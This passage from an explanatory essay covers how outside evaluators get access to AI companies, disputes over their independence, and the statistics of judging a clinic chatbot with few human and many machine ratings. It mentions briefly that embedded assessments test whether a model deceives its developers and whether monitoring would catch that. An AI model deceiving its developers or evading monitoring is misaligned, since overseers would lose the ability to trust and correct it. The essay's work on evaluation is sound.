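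Anthropic's terms with METR meet some of these conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

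This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions.

Under the newer approach, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know how much evidence is hidden but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

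OpenAI offered less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilots it announced in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

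Apollo Research has more time, with six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

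Critics consider conversations with staff essential. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

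OpenAI's assessments in these pilots focus on alignment and safeguards, such as whether a model deceives its developers and whether monitoring would catch the deception, rather than on how the model treats its users.

### The dispute over independence

Money is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. On the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding product, Claude Code. On those facts, Accenture fails the forum's condition against having other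 significant business with the company it evaluates. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither is available yet.

METR is harder to criticize on this ground because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points to other ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the task and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

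In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluation groups, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Bak-Coleman argues that a reasonable outsider would trust the findings less because of these ties, which is the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The paper doesn't claim that the ties have changed any particular finding.

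METR has published unwelcome results despite these ties. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people responded by calling for regulation. One report isn't enough to show whether evaluators hold back in other cases, particularly when readers can't see most of the evidence.

Stricter rules would also shrink an already small field. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the forum has only twelve member organizations, some with overlapping boards and staff. People learn to test frontier models largely by working at or with the companies that build them, so a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude much of the expertise. Pooled funding would remove the direct payment, but it would not train more evaluators, and the company would still decide who gets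 access. A legal right of access, like the one Article 40 gives for large platforms, would address the company's control over access.

The patients' association needs far less access than an employee has. It could ask the clinic for a numbered list of all 2,000 conversations, pick 100 numbers at random itself, and have an independent clinician read those conversations with the names removed. At the prices assumed earlier, this would cost $1,600, and the association could estimate the failure rate as precisely as the clinic can. It would still need the clinic's consent and a way to check that the list is complete.

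## What a small sample can and cannot show

A sample of 100 judgments gives only a rough idea of how often the chatbot fails, whether the clinic or the patients' association draws it. In the earlier example, clinicians marked 20 of 100 random conversations as unacceptable. Suppose ten of those 20 contain advice that could injure a patient who followed it, and the other ten are merely unhelpful. The estimated rate of harmful advice is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 17.4%, so between 110 and 350 of the 2,000 conversations probably contain harmful advice.

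This interval is precise enough for some decisions. If the clinic decided beforehand to withdraw the chatbot at a harm rate above 5%, it should do so, because the whole interval lies above 5%. If its limit was 10%, the sample doesn't show whether the harm rate is above the limit. Even four times as many judgments might not be enough. Finding 40 harmful answers in 400 would give an interval of 7.4% to 13.3%, which is about half as wide but still includes 10%. Machine ratings of the unread conversations may narrow the interval more cheaply.

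### Why the usual interval fails

The interval above uses a different method from the earlier formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. That formula relies on the fact that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution (the central limit theorem). For ten harmful answers in 100, it gives 4.1% to 15.9%, which is a little too low at both ends.

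The formula fails because it computes the standard error from the observed rate. If a sample contains too few harmful answers, both the estimate and the standard error are too small, so the interval is both too low and too narrow. With no harmful answers, the interval is 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot is harmless. If 1% of conversations contain harmful advice, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

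Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem across all possible success rates. They picked 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests of each size for each rate, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. That average is much better than 63% because most of the simulated rates were far from 0 and 1. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow.

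They recommend the Wilson interval, which takes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ would be within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Solving this for p, with z = 1.96, gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For ten harmful answers in 100, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. Its midpoint is 11.5%, about what the clinic would have estimated if it had read four more conversations and found two of them harmful.

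Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. One simple version starts with every harm rate equally likely and updates on the data. For the clinic, it gives an interval of 5.6% to 17.5%. Some statisticians object that the starting assumption is arbitrary. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems that were much better or worse than the assumption implied, the Bayesian intervals were still generally no less reliable than the usual ones.

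The choice of method matters most for rare events. For the 20 unacceptable conversations, the intervals differ only slightly: the usual formula gave 12% to 28%, and the Wilson interval is 13% to 29%. The methods also give nearly the same answer with thousands of cases. For small samples, there is little reason to keep the usual formula, since the better methods take one line of code.

### When no harm appears

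Suppose instead that the clinicians find no harmful advice in 100 conversations. If the true rate is p, each random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

If none of n randomly sampled conversations is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A hundred clean conversations therefore give an upper bound of about 3%, so a log of 2,000 conversations could still contain about 60 harmful answers. The Penda Health audit in Nairobi found no unsafe response in 99 scored cases, which gives a similar bound.

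| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Cost at $16 per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $160 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $480 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,600 |
| 300 | 1% | $4,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $48,000 |

Bounding the rate of harmful answers at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no harmful answers, or 500 hours of clinicians' reading. If one answer is harmful, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases. These figures assume that the clinic chose the number of cases in advance and didn't stop early because the results looked good.

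The clinic's logs contain only 2,000 conversations, too few to establish this bound for future patients. It needs fewer judgments to bound the number of harmful conversations in the logs themselves. If it sampled about 1,260 of them and all were clean, it could be 95% confident that the logs contain at most two harmful ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) similarly treats a benchmark as a fixed bank of questions, so chance enters only through which questions the evaluator picks.

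Rater errors loosen the bound further. If clinicians overlook three in ten harmful answers, finding none in a sample of 100 gives an upper bound of 4.2% instead of 3%. False alarms are a problem in large samples. If clinicians wrongly mark one harmless answer in 300 as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about ten false alarms, more than the three real cases expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A second clinician should check every answer marked as harmful, which takes little time when there are so few.

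### Small groups of patients

An acceptable average can hide bad treatment of a minority. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's conversations are with patients who write in a second language, and the sample includes ten of these conversations. If none of the ten contains harmful advice, the upper bound on the rate of harmful advice for this group is about 26%. If two do, the Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%. Neither result can show whether the chatbot treats these patients as well as the others. A group with 1% of the conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

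To get the upper bound for the second-language patients down to 3%, the clinic needs 100 clean conversations from them. If it sampled from the whole log, it would have to read about 1,000 conversations to find that many. If the logs record the patient's language, it can instead draw 100 at random from the group's 200 conversations, for $1,600. When it computes an overall harm rate, it has to give the group its true weight of one tenth, or the extra conversations will distort the average.

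With ten separate groups, each with its own 95% interval, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. An evaluator who searches the results for the worst-treated group will often find one that looks bad only by chance. It is safer to name the groups of concern before reading any conversations, and to test any surprising result on new ones.

### Comparing two systems

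Now suppose that the clinic wants to know whether a cheaper chatbot does more harm. The old one gives harmful advice 10% of the time and the cheaper one 15%, but the clinic doesn't know this. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. For separate samples, the number of judgments needed for each system is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

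= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The clinic needs about 1,360 judgments across both systems, which would cost nearly $22,000.

With 100 judgments per system, the power is about 19%, so the clinic would miss the difference about four times in five. Any difference it did find would exaggerate the true gap of five points, because with samples this small an observed gap must be about nine points or more to be statistically significant. If the clinic observed 10% and 15%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 4 points in the cheaper system's favor to 14 against it. A supplier could truthfully report "no significant difference" from such a test, but that would not be evidence that the systems are equally safe. A hundred judgments per system are enough to detect a larger difference, such as 10% versus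 25%.

The clinic needs fewer judgments if both systems answer the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, it needs only about 350 questions, or 700 judgments in total. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual intervals were also unreliable for small paired comparisons, but a Bayesian method that modeled the correlation gave correct coverage.

### Cases that resemble each other

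All these calculations treat the 100 conversations as independent. If they come from 20 patients, with five conversations each, some patients will have an illness that the chatbot handles badly every time. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two conversations with the same patient, and m the number of conversations per patient. The variance then grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

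design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 100 conversations carry about as much information as 45 from different patients.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of drawing the same number of problems from fewer sources. It used school mathematics problems, where one template yields many variants with different names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws of problems. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

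A standard remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single cases, but this works badly when the sample contains few groups. In Qiu's tests on programming tasks, the intervals contained the true value 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the interval accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the samples drawn from few sources. A clinic that repeats its evaluation every quarter could do the same, using the first round to plan the later ones.

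### More cases or more raters

Raters often disagree for good reasons. One clinician may worry most about missing a heart attack, and another about frightening healthy patients into emergency rooms. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates four sources of variation in human labels: the difficulty of the case, the rater's stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and real differences in how people see a particular case. It reports signs of all four in a set of language judgments. More careful raters would have fewer lapses, but the differences of view would remain.

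A simplified formula shows how this affects the clinic's estimate. Let C be the variance between cases, S the variance between raters in general strictness, and D the remaining disagreement about particular cases, including lapses. If R raters share the work equally and k of them judge each of the n cases, then

variance of the average = C/n + D/(n·k) + S/R

The last term depends on how many different people do the rating, and reading more cases doesn't reduce it. In the earlier example of unacceptable advice, the variance was 0.08 between conversations and 0.08 from disagreement. If 0.01 of the disagreement variance comes from some clinicians being stricter than others, a typical clinician's rejection rate is about ten points above or below the average. The standard error is then 10.7 points if one clinician reads all 100 conversations, 5.9 if five clinicians read 20 each, and 4.5 if 20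 clinicians read five each. All three options require 100 paid judgments, though training more clinicians adds to the fixed cost.

An interval computed from one clinician's marks would not include this extra uncertainty. Whether it matters depends on whose standard the evaluation is meant to reflect. If the clinic only wants to know what its own medical director would reject, the director can read everything and the last term disappears.

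In the earlier cost example, adding a second rater to each case made the estimate less precise. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to buy one label each for as many cases as possible. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), this result depends on a sufficiently large budget and on particular assumptions about such comparisons. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports supporting experiments, in which studies with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more likely to give the same ranking when repeated than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

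However, one rating per case cannot show how divided people are. If raters reject 20 of 100 conversations, there may be 20 that everyone would reject, or 100 that one person in five would reject. In the first situation the clinic should fix the advice, but in the second it has to decide whose objections count. Having a second clinician read 20 randomly chosen conversations, as suggested earlier, would help tell the two situations apart. The two clinicians would never disagree in the first situation, and would disagree on about six of the 20 conversations in the second.

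The best number of raters per case can be very large when the aim is to capture the whole range of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulator to collections of human ratings and compared two hypothetical models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and one whose answers contained added noise. It varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per case from 1 to 500. For one level of noise, the table gives the smallest total number of ratings tested that could produce a statistically significant difference between the models, and the number of raters per case that worked best at that total.

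| Ratings used | Matching the majority vote | Matching the full spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per case | 1,000 ratings, 120 per case |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per case | 500 ratings, 80 per case |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per case | 1,000 ratings, 140 per case |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per case are often too few, and that evaluators who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten. But with a budget of 500 ratings, collecting 80 per conversation covers only about six conversations, far too few to learn how a chatbot behaves across a clinic's patients. The best number of raters also depends on the statistical criterion. For the same chatbot conversations and the same budget, seven raters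 per case gave the narrowest confidence interval.

Earlier simulations had similar results for ratings on a numerical scale. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that a test with 1,000 cases needed at least 25 raters per case to show a significant difference in the models' average error. When the test instead counted the cases on which each model came closer to the human average, adding cases helped more than adding raters.

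Both sets of simulations treated each rating as coming from a new person, although real raters usually judge many cases. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, and the required budgets rose. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, the best number of raters for measuring average error rose from 40 to 100. This fits the S/R term in the formula, since a strict rater affects every case in the batch.

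Adding raters only where people are likely to disagree would be cheaper, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. The study's models had moderate success predicting disagreement from the text of a case. But they often underestimated it when people took opposite sides, which is where extra raters would be most useful.

With 100 judgments, the clinic has to choose between covering many conversations and getting many judgments on a few. To estimate how often the advice is unacceptable, it should have many clinicians read different conversations. To find out whether patients are divided over, say, blunt advice about weight, it could show five such conversations to 20 patients each. The standard error for each conversation would be at most 11 percentage points, small enough to tell near-agreement from an even split, but the other 1,995 conversations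 would remain almost unexamined.

### More tasks or repeated runs

Language models' answers vary, as raters' judgments do, and the same question can get a safe answer in one run and a harmful one in the next. An evaluator testing a new version must therefore choose between asking more questions and repeating the same ones. If the aim is an average over many questions and new questions are easy to get, it is best to ask each one once, for the same reason that it is best to use one rater per case. Repeats are necessary when one question matters by itself. If the chatbot mishandles a description of stroke symptoms in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the fault nine times in ten. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure would put an upper limit of about 10% on its failure rate for that question.

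Repeats can also show how far to trust the average. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For each of 16 model configurations (a model version with particular settings), it tried to estimate the average success rate across 4,400 attempts, five at each of 880 tasks, from 1,100 of them. If a model's five attempts at each task always had the same outcome, one attempt per task would give the exact average. But an evaluator who saw only one attempt per task could not know this, so they would have to report a wide interval.

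One method samples one attempt at every task and a second attempt at 220 randomly chosen tasks. It uses the number of pairs with different outcomes to bound how much the unseen attempts are likely to differ from the seen ones. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 attempts at random instead leaves about 210 tasks untested on average. At the same 95% confidence level, the method's intervals were narrower on average than those from random drawing in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. With only 15 repeats, they were narrower in nine of the 16.

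The gain depends on covering every task and on attempts that mostly agree. When the method skipped some tasks to repeat others, its median interval was about 30% wider than with random sampling. It also did badly on longer tests with the same budget. Its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons for AI agents that got up to two tries per run, and in 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses.

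LiveCodeBench grades programs automatically as pass or fail, so two different outcomes on one task always mean that the model's programs differed. If clinicians grade two answers to the same health question and mark only one as harmful, the chatbot may have changed its advice, or the clinicians may have applied different standards. To tell which, the clinic would need to have some answers graded twice, leaving fewer judgments for new questions. The narrower intervals also describe only the 880 chosen tasks, and repeating those tasks doesn't show how the model would handle questions the evaluator didn't think to ask.

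## Correcting many machine judgments with a few human ones

A machine judge could rate all 2,000 of the clinic's conversations for about $36, at the prices assumed earlier, but it might be far too harsh or too lenient. The clinicians set the standard the clinic cares about, but they can read only 100 conversations. The clinic can have the machine rate every conversation and the clinicians rate a small random sample, then use that sample to measure the machine's error and correct for it.

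### Building the estimate

Suppose the machine judge marks 560 of the 2,000 conversations as unacceptable, or 28%. For the random 100 that the clinicians read, the clinic has two sets of marks:

| | Machine: unacceptable | Machine: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: unacceptable | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Clinician: acceptable | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The machine marked 25 of these conversations and the clinicians marked 20, so the machine was five points too harsh. The clinic takes those five points off the machine's average for the whole log:

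corrected estimate = machine average on all N cases + average of (human − machine) on the n cases

= 28% + (20% − 25%) = 23%

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many random samples it would average out to the share the clinicians would have marked if they had read all 2,000 conversations. The machine's average on each sample would likewise average out to its average on the whole log, so the two machine averages cancel, leaving only the clinicians' average.

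This argument holds even if the machine is a poor judge. If the machine marked every conversation as unacceptable, the estimate would be 100% + (20% − 100%) = 20%, which is what the clinicians found by themselves. But the sample has to be random, because the machine's error on complaints, for example, may be quite different from its error on other conversations.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. If the machine flipped a coin for each conversation, the standard error would rise from 4 points to 6.3. Even with the judge in the table, it falls only to 3.8. The remedy is to apply only part of the correction, which is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

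estimate = human average on the n cases + λ × (machine average on all N cases − machine average on the n cases)

= 20% + λ × (28% − 25%)

In this form, the machine's ratings show whether the sample was typical. The machine marked a smaller share of conversations in the sample than in the whole log, so the sample was probably a little better than the log, and the clinicians' 20% is probably a little low. The weight λ sets how much of the gap between the machine's two rates to add to the 20%, from none at λ = 0 to all of it at λ = 1.

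The best λ depends on how well the machine's marks predict the clinicians'. The clinicians rejected 60% of the conversations the machine marked (15 of 25) and 7% of those it passed (5 of 75). The difference, 0.53, is the best λ when both averages cover the clinic's log in this way. With this λ, the estimate is 21.6%, with a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 28%. The clinicians' ratings alone gave an interval of 12% to 28%.

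Extra machine ratings can't replace the human ones. When a machine judge compares two answers and picks the longer one, the longer answer may be better, or the judge may favor length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that evaluators can't estimate this bias from the comparisons alone and subtract it, though they often try. If you raise the quality score of every long answer by some amount and lower the assumed bias by the same amount, every predicted comparison stays the same. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real machine comparisons, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. To separate quality from bias, an evaluator needs some trusted labels or has to show the judge short and long versions of the same content.

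### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats it as a case of missing data, in which clinicians' ratings exist for 100 conversations and are missing for 1,900. An analyst can fill the gaps with predictions, which works only if the predictions are right on average. Another option is to give more weight to the existing ratings, a method that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Each conversation in the clinic's sample had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so its rating counts for 20 conversations.

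The doubly robust estimator, which dates from the 1990s, uses both. Every conversation contributes its predicted rating, and those a clinician has read also contribute the actual rating minus the predicted one, multiplied by 20. The average of these contributions is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. In most missing-data problems the analyst has to guess the probabilities, since nobody knows exactly why some patients drop out of a trial. The clinic sets them itself, so the average is valid even if the predictions are poor.

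Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to language systems. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers and combined them with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. They proved that no unbiased method could do better than theirs in the worst case with the same information. Their method still reduced the cost of human judgments by only 7% to 13%, partly because the metrics predicted those judgments poorly. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE scores and human judgments was 0.31.

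Angelopoulos and colleagues gave this family of methods its current name, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Their original version applies the full correction, and a later one, PPI++, estimates λ from the data. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that, for a simple average, the approach is equivalent to the one from 2018. The predictions have changed more than the statistics since then, because a language model can read a whole conversation and apply the clinic's rubric, whereas ROUGE could only count words.

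### How many human judgments the machine is worth

The effective sample size is the number of human judgments that alone would give the same precision. Kim's formula for it is

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − ρ²)]

where n* is the effective sample size, π = n/N is the share of cases that people rate, and ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the machine's. The 1 inside the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people had rated all N cases. The rest is the penalty for relying on predictions, which disappears when ρ² = 1.

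With 2,000 conversations and 100 clinician judgments, the formula gives:

| ρ² | Effective sample size | Standard error | Ceiling with unlimited machine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.0 points | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 3.4 points | 143 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 2.9 points | 200 |
| 0.7 | 299 | 2.3 points | 333 |
| 0.9 | 690 | 1.5 points | 1,000 |

The upper limit is n/(1 − ρ²). At moderate correlations, 2,000 machine ratings already come close to it, so the clinic would gain almost nothing by having the machine rate another 20,000 conversations.

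The machine judge in the example has a ρ² of one third, so combining its ratings with the clinicians' 100 judgments gives an estimate as precise as 146 clinician judgments would. The judge agrees with the clinicians on 85 conversations out of 100, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80 and add no precision. Another 46 clinician judgments would cost $736 ($15 each, plus $1 to prepare each conversation), while the machine ratings cost $36, though setting up the judge could cancel that saving in the first round.

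Kim mainly uses the formula to plan a study. An evaluator who wants the precision of 200 human ratings and expects a ρ² of 0.7 needs 65 human ratings if the machine rates 2,000 cases, or 100 if it rates 400. The evaluator always needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human ratings, which is 60 here. If the clinic accepted its original standard error of 4 points, it would need only 68 clinician judgments and would save about $500.

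Evaluators commonly collect some expert ratings, check that a machine judge agrees with them often enough, and then report only the machine's scores. Kim objects that the expert ratings then play no part in the result, and that nobody has worked out how many ratings the check requires. Kim's approach needs no agreement threshold, because a weak judge contributes less to the result.

A machine judge may be reliable on some kinds of case and unreliable on others. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It makes sense to have people rate more of the kinds of case that the machine judges badly. If the groups are otherwise equally variable, the best share to sample from each is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation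 between machine and human ratings in that group.

Unequal sampling saves little, however. Kim takes 1,000 cases, half with a ρ² of 0.8 and half with 0.3, and aims for an effective sample of 200. Sampling both halves equally takes about 101 human ratings, while the best division takes 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. When the two values were 0.8 and 0.1, unequal sampling saved at most 12.9% over equal sampling, and when they were 0.6 and 0.3 it saved barely 2%. A bad division can take far more ratings than equal sampling. Taking 150 from the half that the machine handles well and 45 from the other requires 195 ratings for the same precision. An evaluator who doesn't know where the judge is weak should therefore sample equally, although one with good predictions for individual cases can give each case its own probability of being sampled.

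### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine ratings the evaluator collects. In the formula, this means ρ² can't exceed one half.

Suppose a judge grades a system's answers to true-or-false questions and marks an answer wrong whenever the judge would have given the other one. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is no more accurate overall than the system, the system must be right in at least half of these disagreements, so at least half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

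The most useful judge that meets this condition rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. (This leaves aside a judge so reliably wrong that the evaluator could reverse its marks.) Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the system's. The squared correlation between its marks and the truth is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with its marks are worth at most 180 human labels alone. In general, such a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most twice the system's accuracy, which approaches two only as the system approaches perfection.

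The proof assumes that each case gets a yes-or-no score, the human label counts as the truth, people label a random sample, and the method is unbiased. A somewhat weaker version of the result holds if the machine gives graded scores. For the clinic, the judge's accuracy is its agreement with the clinicians, 85%, and the system's accuracy is the share of acceptable conversations, 80%. The judge is therefore just accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply, but with a ρ² of one third it still can't make 100 human judgments worth more than 150.

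The condition is much harder to escape when failures are rare. If 99% of the chatbot's conversations are free of harmful advice, a judge that looks for harm has to agree with the clinicians more than 99% of the time. If it agrees less often, at least half of its alarms are false. Evaluators need the most help when failures are rare, because they would otherwise have to read thousands of clean conversations, but that is also when they are least likely to get more than a doubling.

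Uncorrected machine ratings do worse, even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a system's score by up to 15 points in either direction, and the error can differ between systems. Raw scores are therefore sure to rank two systems correctly only if the systems differ by more than 30 points. On yes-or-no questions, if every system correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus others, the raw ranking is exactly reversed. This happens because the best system disagrees with the judge most often, and the judge marks each disagreement as a mistake.

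Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a saving of more than a factor of two in their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations. They saw larger savings only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

A different correction comes from medical screening, where doctors estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

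estimate = (share that the machine marks − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The clinic's judge caught 15 of the 20 conversations that the clinicians rejected, a detection rate of 75%. It wrongly marked 10 of the 80 that they accepted, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. The estimate is (28% − 12.5%) / (75% − 12.5%) = 24.8%.

Its standard error is nearly 6 points, so the clinic would have got a more precise estimate from the clinicians' ratings alone. The formula uses those ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence that 20 of 100 random conversations were unacceptable. If the human sample is random and the machine rates a very large number of cases, the effective sample size is n × ρ²/(1 − ρ²), exactly n less than with the weighted correction. This beats human ratings alone only when ρ² is above one half, and Dorner and colleagues rule that out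 for a judge no more accurate than the system.

In return, the error-rate formula lets the clinic reuse old human ratings. Suppose next quarter's chatbot is worse, and 40% of its conversations are unacceptable. The clinic has no money for new clinician ratings, so it runs only the same judge, which marks 37.5% of all conversations as unacceptable. Subtracting last quarter's five points gives 32.5%. The weighted version gives 26.7%, because it gives weight to last quarter's 20%. The error-rate formula gives (37.5% − 12.5%) / 62.5% = 40%, which is correct. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, too, correcting by the difference between human and machine averages gave biased estimates once the share of good answers changed, while the error-rate formula did not.

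That result depends on the judge's two error rates staying the same, but they may change, since a new version of a chatbot can make new kinds of mistakes. If the old version was too vague about symptoms and the new one recommends wrong doses, a judge that caught three quarters of the old failures may catch far fewer of the new ones. The clinic can't find this out from old ratings, so it should have clinicians read at least some new conversations each quarter.

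Either correction is far better than none. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Such a judge overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. The usual 95% intervals around the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

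### What newer judges achieve

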